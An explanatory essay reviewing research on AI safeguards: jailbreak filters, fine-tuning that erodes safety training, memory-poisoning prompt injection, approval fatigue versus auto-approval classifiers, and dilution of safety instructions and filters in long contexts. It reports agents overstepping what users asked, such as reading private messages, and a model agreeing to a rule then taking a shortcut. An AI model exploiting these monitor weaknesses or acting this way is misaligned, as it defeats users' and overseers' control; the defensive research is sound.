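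*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in commercial use at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the filter and supply at least 30 examples. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, selects those that best correct the filter's mistakes, and retrains the filter on them. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help, whereas staff working by hand had managed three or four a month.

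### How long is the gap?

An attack stays useful until someone notices it, fixes the weakness and updates the running product. Published figures mostly measure how long the fix takes. Sangfor's automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. But the process starts only after staff confirm a threat, and the company learns of some threats from customer complaints, by which time an attacker may have been using the method for weeks.

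Peng and colleagues, too, assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They add that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. Repairing the filter the next day would be too late if one answer could help someone cause a disaster.

Fixing a weakness in a model's weights takes longer. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked in more than 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1 and fewer than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say when GPT-Red found it, but the company had been training these attackers for about six months when it published the result in July 2026. The fix therefore probably took no more than about half a year, and the releases in between may have included part of it. Anyone still using GPT-5.1 is still exposed to the attack.

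So it makes sense to use a filter as a stopgap until the next hardened model is ready. OpenAI uses filters as well as hardening its models, and for GPT-5.6 it extended the filters to cover jailbreaks that its automated testing had found. Organisations do much the same when they block a new scam at the mail gateway and add it to staff training later.

### Further training can erase hardening

A model's weights do not change until someone trains it again. Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular job, and this can weaken its safety training even when the new material is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows this for two small models fine-tuned on school mathematics, computer code, and judging whether film reviews were positive. Attacks succeeded more often after the fine-tuning, and even more often when the new material included some harmful examples. The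 paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one, and tests training methods that preserve the old skill.

The loss can be large. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning models that process speech on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from below 10% to as much as 87%. That is closer to a worst case than to an average, because the researchers chose the recordings for their closeness to harmful ones. The review in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites other work that also finds that the choice of harmless examples matters.

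Researchers don't yet agree on why safety training is so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response, so a small change there undoes it. Another is that safety training depends on a small part of the weights. A third is that the model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in its original training, which used far more text.

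A company that fine-tunes a model for bookkeeping has to consider whether the fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, a risk nobody expects from sending an employee on a bookkeeping course. It should rerun its safety tests afterwards, as Microsoft (2026) recommends. Most research on this risk measures whether models still refuse harmful requests. Resistance to prompt injection might weaken more or less than refusal does.

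### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. A filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Hardening is part of the weights and comes with the download, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model. Microsoft found that a very small amount of further training removed the safety training of 15 open-weight models. The developer also can't make people update copies they have already downloaded.

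How much it matters that a user can undo the hardening depends on who the attacker is. A user who could be harmed by a prompt injection has good reason to keep the protection. Chen and colleagues published their hardened models for people who want to build safer agents, so this weakness doesn't undermine their plan. Neither a filter nor hardening offers much protection against a user who is set on a jailbreak and has the weights on their own machine.

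### Agents that remember

Many assistants now have persistent memory, which means that software saves notes and places them in the context of later sessions. The system as a whole can therefore change after an attack, even though the model's weights stay frozen.

Some researchers use this to build defences that learn. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes one that turns past failures into written rules and applies a rule when a new input has a similar structure. *Membrane* (2026) compares two copies of a safety memory, one frozen and one that keeps learning during use. The system had to judge each request before learning from it. On the three families of jailbreak that most often beat the frozen copy, learning lowered the attack success rate by 39.4, 18.8 and 13.5 percentage points.

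Attackers can write to an assistant's memory as well. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents that get an assistant to save a false note about its user, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand or always wants files sent to a certain address. The attack works only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes meant to influence an agent's actions. When agents retrieved a false note in a later session, they did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

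An ordinary prompt injection ends with the session, but a false note in the agent's memory can affect many later sessions, even when the malicious document no longer appears. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover such attacks. Testing for them requires a series of linked sessions, which *MemoryDojo* (2026) uses in its benchmark. Its attacker can alter some of what the agent reads in one session but can't change the user's requests, the memory software or anything the agent's tools return later.

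*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) warns that defences that learn from experience have the same weakness if nothing controls what enters their memory. Somebody or something has to decide which lessons are true. In *Membrane*, a reviewer model does this. It comes from a different model family than the filter it teaches, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. An attacker who can fool the reviewer could still teach the filter a false lesson.

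## Do filters tire as people do?

Employees in the 2022 trial saw warnings too rarely to show much habituation. Many people get several warnings or permission requests a day, and a warning may stop working once it becomes routine. Repetition is far greater for filters, some of which check almost everything an AI agent does.

### How people habituate to warnings

When people first see something, their brain forms a mental model of it. Later, the brain compares what they see with that model, and if the two match, they pay less attention and rely on memory. The comparison is automatic, so people can stop reading a warning without deciding to ignore it.

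Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed this process in fifteen people over a five-day working week. Each person lay in a brain scanner at the same time every day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half rotated through four versions, one with a warning symbol, one with a red background and two with movement. The researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day, to separate habituation, which weakens responses only to what is familiar, from tiredness, which weakens responses to everything.

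Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell each time people saw a warning again. Their eyes also rested on fewer points per viewing, 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. People habituated more slowly to warnings that changed, but the changes did not improve overnight recovery. The study had only 15 participants, which is normal for brain scanning, and showed them 160 warnings a day, more than almost anyone sees outside a laboratory.

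The second experiment was closer to ordinary life and measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students used their own phones to download and rate three apps every weekday from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card. They saw fewer than five messages a day on average, and about a third included one of the four.

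Students whose messages always looked the same and students whose messages kept changing both began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the first group refused 55% and the second refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each further message lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% in the first group and 1.2% in the second. A typical student saw about 70 messages, so these small drops added up.

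Vance and colleagues call another possible explanation "crying wolf". None of the risky apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty. The researchers reply that the changing messages were just as empty, yet people went on obeying them. That is a good argument that appearance matters, because the groups differed in nothing else. But it doesn't show how much of the decline in both groups came from habituation and how much came from seeing that nothing bad happened.

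### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can run commands on its user's computer. In manual mode it asks for approval first, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may simply prefer a different plan.

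A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place.

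The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of that command was random.

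Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, it explains little of the gap between people and the classifier, because the testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early. They may have picked up the habit of approving in other work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

### Would real use look the same?

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits when customers can leave it running for longer. The study's design probably widened the gap. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and a classifier that compares commands with the user's request can easily catch a clearly dangerous command that did not arise from the task.

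Catch rates also mean little without false positive rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a big improvement for people who approve everything but arguably worse for those who review each action carefully.

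Harder cases produce much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim is clear but the limits on what the agent may do are not. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the classifier missed as many as 81% of the dangerous actions in this outside testing. The classifier's scope did not cover 36.8% of actions. Auto mode lets an agent edit files within a project unchecked, on the grounds that the user can review those edits later. Ordinary work includes both obvious and ambiguous cases, and neither test shows the proportion of each.

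Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is more directly relevant, but a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

People can also do far better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

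Their task was easier because the requests described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third deserved a refusal, which gave people a reason to keep reading. The 13.6% in Anthropic's study therefore applies to rare dangers among many technical requests in long sessions, and is not a general measure of human vigilance. Unfortunately, users of coding agents usually face that mix of requests.

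### Why a filter does not habituate

People habituate because each warning leaves a trace in memory. A filter's weights are frozen, so they are the same after a thousand checks as before the first. The software also assembles the input for each check afresh. In auto mode, this input is a fixed set of rules, the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. It leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the filter to approve an action. A fast first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and errs towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about whatever the first flagged. Nothing carries over from one check to the next except what the software puts into the next input.

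That exception matters because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but had mistaken something earlier in the session for the user's consent, sometimes the user's approval of a similar action. This resembles habituation, since an earlier approval makes a later one more likely. But the cause is a line in the classifier's input, and removing that line would end the effect at the next check. By contrast, Vance and colleagues' participants had only partly recovered from habituation after a night away from the warnings.

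Frozen weights rule out habituation, but a model can still do worse as its input grows. The flat catch rate in Anthropic's study was measured on one classifier in sessions of a certain length, so it may not hold for other filters or longer sessions.

### The same mistake every time

A filter that always starts from the same state will also repeat its mistakes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that runs a project's own clean-up routine, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A filter that reads only the command has the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them however often it checks.

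Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. They tested six existing safeguards, and between 35.3% and 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the safeguard. The safeguards that judged by the text blocked the harmless commands along with the dangerous ones.

The researchers' own system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the project, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. The improvement came from better information. A well-rested person who saw only the command could not have told the two projects apart either.

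A filter makes the same mistakes for every customer, just as every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a mistake can use it again. But the developer can also study a repeatable mistake and correct it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had beaten auto mode, and Anthropic improved the classifier. On a second set, which Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. For the misread consent, Anthropic found no change to the instructions that did more good than harm.

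A filter built on a language model isn't always consistent, though. Yan had a model label what 20 software tools could do, ten times for each tool. The ten clear cases got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels on different runs. So a filter might block a borderline action once and allow it on the next attempt. This is random variation, not fatigue, because nothing carries over from one run to the next.

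### Where people come back in

Even with a filter, people still make some of the decisions. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million sequences if the errors were independent. But they are not independent, because when the classifier wrongly blocks something the user needs, the agent may try a close variant and be blocked again for the same reason. The user, who has reviewed nothing for a while, then has to work out whether the agent is doing something dangerous or the filter is repeating a mistake.

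Such requests can at least be rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The filter, a separate agent, approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had 720 requests to review instead of three. If repetition is what dulls people's attention, they should review each request more carefully when there are so few.

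Yan's study is a reason for caution about filtering. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. A session of 18 actions is too short to show whether filtering prevents fatigue over weeks or months. But the study does show that people can approve many of the harmful actions a filter catches, even when they get few requests and should refuse most of them.

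A third group could set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When an "ask" rule later required their approval for an action that went too far, they gave it 67% of the time. People seem to like making the decision themselves more than they like refusing.

Some apparent fatigue may come from the requests themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that spells out an action's consequences. People who used it approved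 fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who saw the same evidence in a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against assuming that frequent approval means people have come to trust the agent, since habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving would look the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of requests.

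Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports another Anthropic study, which found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who had merely stopped paying attention would interrupt less, so some experienced users have probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

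### Does it help to vary a filter?

Changing a warning's appearance helps people because the warning no longer matches their mental model of it. A filter has no memory of earlier inputs, so rewording its instructions can't help in the same way. Variation might still be useful because it makes a safeguard harder to predict and can keep one mistake from recurring every time.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, use variation for the first purpose. Many systems put fixed markers around a user's text to separate it from the operator's instructions, and an attacker who works out the markers can imitate them. The researchers' software picks a pair of markers at random for each request. Suppose there are *n* pairs, and an attack works with probability *p* even when the attacker guesses the wrong pair. If a correct guess always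 succeeds, the overall chance of success is:

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *p*

With 100 pairs and *p* at 5%, this comes to 5.95%. More pairs bring the figure closer to 5% but never below it, because varying the markers only protects against guessing. The remaining risk depends on how reliably the model follows the markers. The markers are part of the prompt, not a filter, but Wang and colleagues note that a fixed filter has the same weakness once attackers know what it blocks.

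Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generated new markers for every request. On one Llama model, a disguised attack worked in 38 of 100 attempts, compared with 88 when the markers came from a fixed list. On a DeepSeek model, the figures were 38 and 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second purpose requires filters that make different mistakes. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) finds that some attacks are caught by only one of three defences, so the three together do better than any one of them. Switching between filters at random would achieve less than running them together. If three filters each miss a different tenth of all attacks, random switching still misses a tenth on average, although no single attack gets through every time. Running all three on every input would miss nothing, but it would also block every harmless request that any one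 of them flags.

Real filters are unlikely to differ that neatly, because language models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Attacks differ from exam questions, so the overlap between security filters could be larger or smaller. But a second filter that works from different evidence, such as Caper's report of what a command changed, seems more likely to catch the first one's mistakes than another model reading the same text.

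## Do safety instructions weaken as the context grows?

An operator who wants an AI agent to keep customer data private usually writes that rule once, in the system prompt. The agent may then work for hours, and the same context fills with the files it reads, its tool calls and its replies. The rule stays at the top, unchanged, but models often follow it less reliably as more text comes after it, an effect called context dilution. Dilution can also affect filters, which don't habituate but may miss a harmful passage in a long document that they would have caught in a short one.

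### Attention as a share

A language model brings together information from different parts of its context through a mechanism called attention. Each layer of the network has several attention heads. For every new token, a head gives each token in the context a score *s* for relevance and turns the score into a weight, *e*^*s*. It then divides each weight by the total, so that the results are shares that add up to 1, and blends information from the tokens in those proportions. An instruction's share is therefore:

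weight of the instruction's tokens ÷ weight of all tokens

Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens, each with a score of 2 and therefore a weight of *e*², or about 7.39. Every other token has a score of 0 and a weight of 1. The instruction's total weight is 739.

- Among 2,000 other tokens, its share is 739 ÷ 2,739, or 27%.
- Among 32,000 other tokens, its share is 739 ÷ 32,739, or 2.3%.

The instruction's weight is the same in both cases, but the total weight has grown. For the instruction to keep its 27% share, each of its tokens would need 16 times the weight, which means adding ln 16, or about 2.8, to each token's score. Software could get the same result by placing 16 copies of the instruction in the context, one for every 2,000 tokens of other text.

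This example has one head and two fixed scores. A real model has many heads, and their scores depend on the content, so a privacy rule could get a much higher score when the model is about to write a customer's address. Later tokens can also pick up traces of an instruction indirectly, from earlier replies in which the model followed it.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked how much attention one head in a Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt. The share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. Context length alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have produced a steady decline throughout.

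Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured activations instead of attention, which can be misleading because trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token even though it carries little information. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how far apart the activations remained. If a head gave every token equal attention, 16 times as much text would cut the prompt's share of attention to about a sixteenth. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference in activations shrank more slowly, at a rate that would leave between a seventh and a fifth of it after the same increase in text. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution, the difference stopped shrinking or grew, which is good evidence that dilution causes the fading. The models had at most about 1.5 billion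 parameters and the texts ran to about 2,000 tokens, so the exact rate may not hold for large models.

### Do chatbots still drift?

Li and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour changes as its attention to the system prompt fades. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French. They then went back to each point in the conversation, asked a test question, and had a program score whether the answer followed the system prompt. Llama 2 70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds and gradually began following the other chatbot's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models date from 2023.

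Newer models do better. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as a length limit or a required format, and then asked ordinary questions on the same subject. An answer passed only if it obeyed the rule and dealt with the question. The average pass rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 64% to 54%, and it produced 47 of the 79 failures. The other six models also took a longer test on number, format and logic rules, and obeyed them 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

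So most current models can follow a simple rule throughout a long, friendly chat. This is harder for agents because tool results and files fill their context much faster than conversation does.

### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested rules in this setting, with 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model played an assistant investigating a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The investigation continued until a set turn between 5 and 25, when the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checked the summary against all eight rules.

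The clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3. These are its results in trials without any added material:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit mark | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
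| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's abstract describes this as compliance with prohibitions falling from 73% to 33% while compliance with requirements held at 100%. Those figures cover one prohibition, the bullet-point rule, and one requirement, the incident number. Among the other four prohibitions, compliance fell steeply only for the rule against code blocks. Bullet points and code blocks suit a long technical summary more than the word "however" does, so compliance may depend as much on how well the forbidden item suits the task as on whether the rule is a prohibition.

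Other models behaved differently. Qwen 3.5 obeyed the bullet-point rule 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it also left out the required audit mark in more than half of its summaries at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Gamage doesn't know why, but the result shows that dilution on this scale is not inevitable.

Requirements may last longer than prohibitions because each reply that meets one, such as by including the incident number, gives the model an example to copy. A reply that avoids bullet points leaves no such visible example, and a single reply that uses them gives the model a pattern to repeat. Gamage thinks fading attention to the policy file is the main cause of the decline but accepts that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

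It is also uncertain how far the result applies to security. All eight rules were about formatting, chosen because a program can check them exactly and because safety training does not reinforce them. A model that breaks a rule against bullet points might still refuse to reveal a password. The abstract refers to system-prompt instructions, but the system prompt in these trials only described the job, and the rules were in a file that the user told the model to read. Developers train models to give system prompts more authority than outside content, so the model might have followed the same rules for longer if they had been in the system prompt.

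### Filters can be diluted

A filter normally gets its instructions afresh for each check, so they don't end up far back in a long history. But in a longer document, the harmful text it needs to detect makes up a smaller share of what it reads. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took harmful requests and responses from 17 existing test sets and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text, making documents of about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 filters, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. On average, the filters flagged 76% of the harmful passages in the shortest documents and 25% in the longest. Their accuracy on harmless passages barely changed.

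The size of the drop varied widely between filters. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard fell from 86% to almost nothing. Part of the loss came from unusable answers, which made up about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the greatest length. In user prompts of about 16,000 words, the filters did 31 points better when the harmful passage was at the start or end than when it was somewhere in the middle.

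Lengthening a document also dilutes its harmful part, and either change could make the harm harder to detect. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a second set of documents by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole length. Detection then fell only from 85% to 67.5%. About 18 points of the original loss therefore seem to come from length itself, and most of the remaining 33 or so from dilution. The split is approximate because filters don't normally process documents that repeat one passage hundreds of times.

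The researchers also measured attention inside six of the filters. Attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five while the document grew 128-fold. It would have fallen far more under the simple calculation with fixed scores, so the filters partly compensated for the added length, but not enough. Hiding the surrounding text from the filters in documents of 8,000 words or more raised detection from 48% to 70%.

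This is consistent with the flat catch rate of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, because the classifier's restricted input stays fairly short and the command it judges is the newest item in that input.

### Sheer volume or competing content?

If any long text weakens an instruction, operators should limit how long a session runs, but if only certain kinds of text do, they should look at what they put in the context.

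Gamage tested whether the content or the amount of added text matters by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to some trials. Other trials instead included similar descriptions of monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations or security. This neutral text was somewhat longer, but it did only 38% as much damage as the cloud tools in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that content matters. Across all the trials, however, the number of tokens predicted failures, while the number of turns did not, which suggests that the amount of text matters.

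Gamage ran the padding test only on those two models, and neither had a recorded decline in following particular rules. At turn 5, the added cloud tools lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 on they made little difference, and by turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without them. If the amount of context were the main cause, the 10,000 extra tokens should have kept lowering compliance. Mistral may instead have been copying its own earlier bulleted replies.

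*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also suggests that models' earlier replies influence their later ones. It tracked models whose users kept pressing for something harmful. Safety fell from nearly complete at the start to about 45% by depth 11, and it did not recover when users' messages became less hostile. A model that has begun to go along with a harmful aim may treat its earlier replies as a reason to continue, though the paper does not say that the accumulated context is the only cause.

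Some failures have nothing to do with context length. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked models to open files one at a time when they also had a batch-processing tool. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then used a shortcut. The content of the instruction explained 36% of the variation in compliance, while its position in the context explained 9%. An operator who sees an agent break a rule at turn 30 should therefore check whether it would also have broken the rule at turn 1.

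Both the amount and the content of the other text affect an instruction's share of attention, because that text's total weight depends on the number of tokens and their scores. In the earlier example of an instruction among 2,000 other tokens, adding 10,000 more with a score of 0 lowers the instruction's share from 27% to 5.8%. If the new tokens are more relevant to the task and have a score of 1, the share drops to 2.5%. If the model has learned to give padding a score of −3, the share drops only to about 23%, so the padding might do almost no harm.

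The filter results seem to show the opposite. Harmless text on the same subject as the harmful passage hurt detection roughly two to four points less than unrelated text did. But filters and agents perform different tasks. Text about cloud tools gives an agent more material to act on, whereas text about a risky subject may make a filter more sensitive to risk, as Chen, Wu and Hu suggest.

Gamage proposes an experiment that would help settle the matter for agents. It would give a model a long history in which all of its earlier replies followed the rules, and test whether the model still starts to break them. If it doesn't, copying earlier violations was the main problem, and software could deal with that by correcting the first violation.

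### Repeating the instruction

The obvious remedy is to repeat the rule. An early version is the self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks. They took the idea from psychology, where people use self-reminders to act as they intend. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) describes software that adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to be responsible, then repeats the point after the user's request. The second reminder is therefore among the last things the model reads before it answers. The benchmark tested the method on 17 models that had broken safety rules in more than 80% of its tests, and also checked whether the reminder made them refuse harmless requests.

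Reminders have some effect on agents. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), adding an explicit safety warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour in most models and for most kinds of risk. The gains were uneven, though, and the paper does not present warnings as a substitute for permission controls or monitoring. Attackers who know about a reminder can also look for inputs that work despite it.

None of this shows that a reminder reverses dilution, because that would require testing one late in a long context. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, and states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it. Li and colleagues tested reminders on Llama 2 by repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. This kept the chatbot closer to its instructions, especially in later rounds, but used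 up much of the context. In general, the more strongly they reinforced the prompt, the worse the model did on an unrelated test of knowledge.

Zhu and Yuan restated rules after models had broken them. This fully restored compliance in 53% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 67% to 100% for the other models that had failed. Some of those percentages are based on very few cases (GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had failed only twice). Still, a reminder doesn't always work, even when the model has just read it.

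Operators could instead increase the attention that the instruction receives, without adding any text. The earlier calculation suggests an increase that grows with the logarithm of the context's length. Xiang tried this and found that models followed instructions more often than with no increase, but no more often than with a constant increase of the same average size. The models also began to echo the instruction in their answers.

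#### Which reminder, and when?

A long system prompt may contain dozens of rules, and repeating all of them every few turns uses tokens on rules that don't currently apply. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software sends a short reminder when a particular rule is relevant. For example, if the system prompt tells the agent to run tests after editing code, a reminder is useful just after an edit. Such reminders are similar to just-in-time warnings for people.

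The developers found that agents complied noticeably more often when the reminder appeared as a user message than when it appeared as a system message. They believe that after 40 turns, another system message doesn't stand out. But users and attackers can also write in the user's part of the context, so a model that readily obeys reminders there may be easier to fool with a false one.

Repeating a rule can also make models follow it after it no longer applies. In one of Zhu and Yuan's tests, the user changed or withdrew a rule while the software kept repeating the old version. The models enforced the outdated rule in 74% of cases, but never did so when the software updated its list of rules. Someone or something therefore has to track which rules still apply, and for a security rule, that must not be just anyone who writes in the conversation.

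*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) proposes storing standing instructions separately and supplying them again at every turn. In its worked example, a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. Both the new system and an ordinary model obey at turn 1 and fail at turn 4, and only the new system obeys at turn 10. One example proves little, but it illustrates that a model can fail to follow an instruction even when it has just been given that instruction again.

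### Checking in chunks

Software can undo the dilution for filters by cutting a long document into short pieces, having the filter check each one separately, and flagging the whole document if any piece looks harmful. A harmful passage that was a fraction of a percent of the document then makes up much of its piece.

Chen, Wu and Hu tried this with six filters, using chunks of 64 to 512 words. They scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Without chunking, the score fell from 83 for the shortest documents to 40 for the longest. With chunking, it fell only from 85 to 79. Chunking also raised the average detection rate from 65% to 81% for jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in a long harmless text.

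Checking many pieces creates many chances for a false alarm. A document of 32,768 words makes 128 chunks of 256 words. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless chunk in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of harmless documents of that length:

1 − 0.999^128 ≈ 0.12

The main test probably understates this problem, because the researchers had already run the Wikipedia text through several filters in small pieces and removed anything a filter flagged. Chunking still improved the combined score by 12 to 24 points when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text, so the benefit does not depend on that preparation alone.

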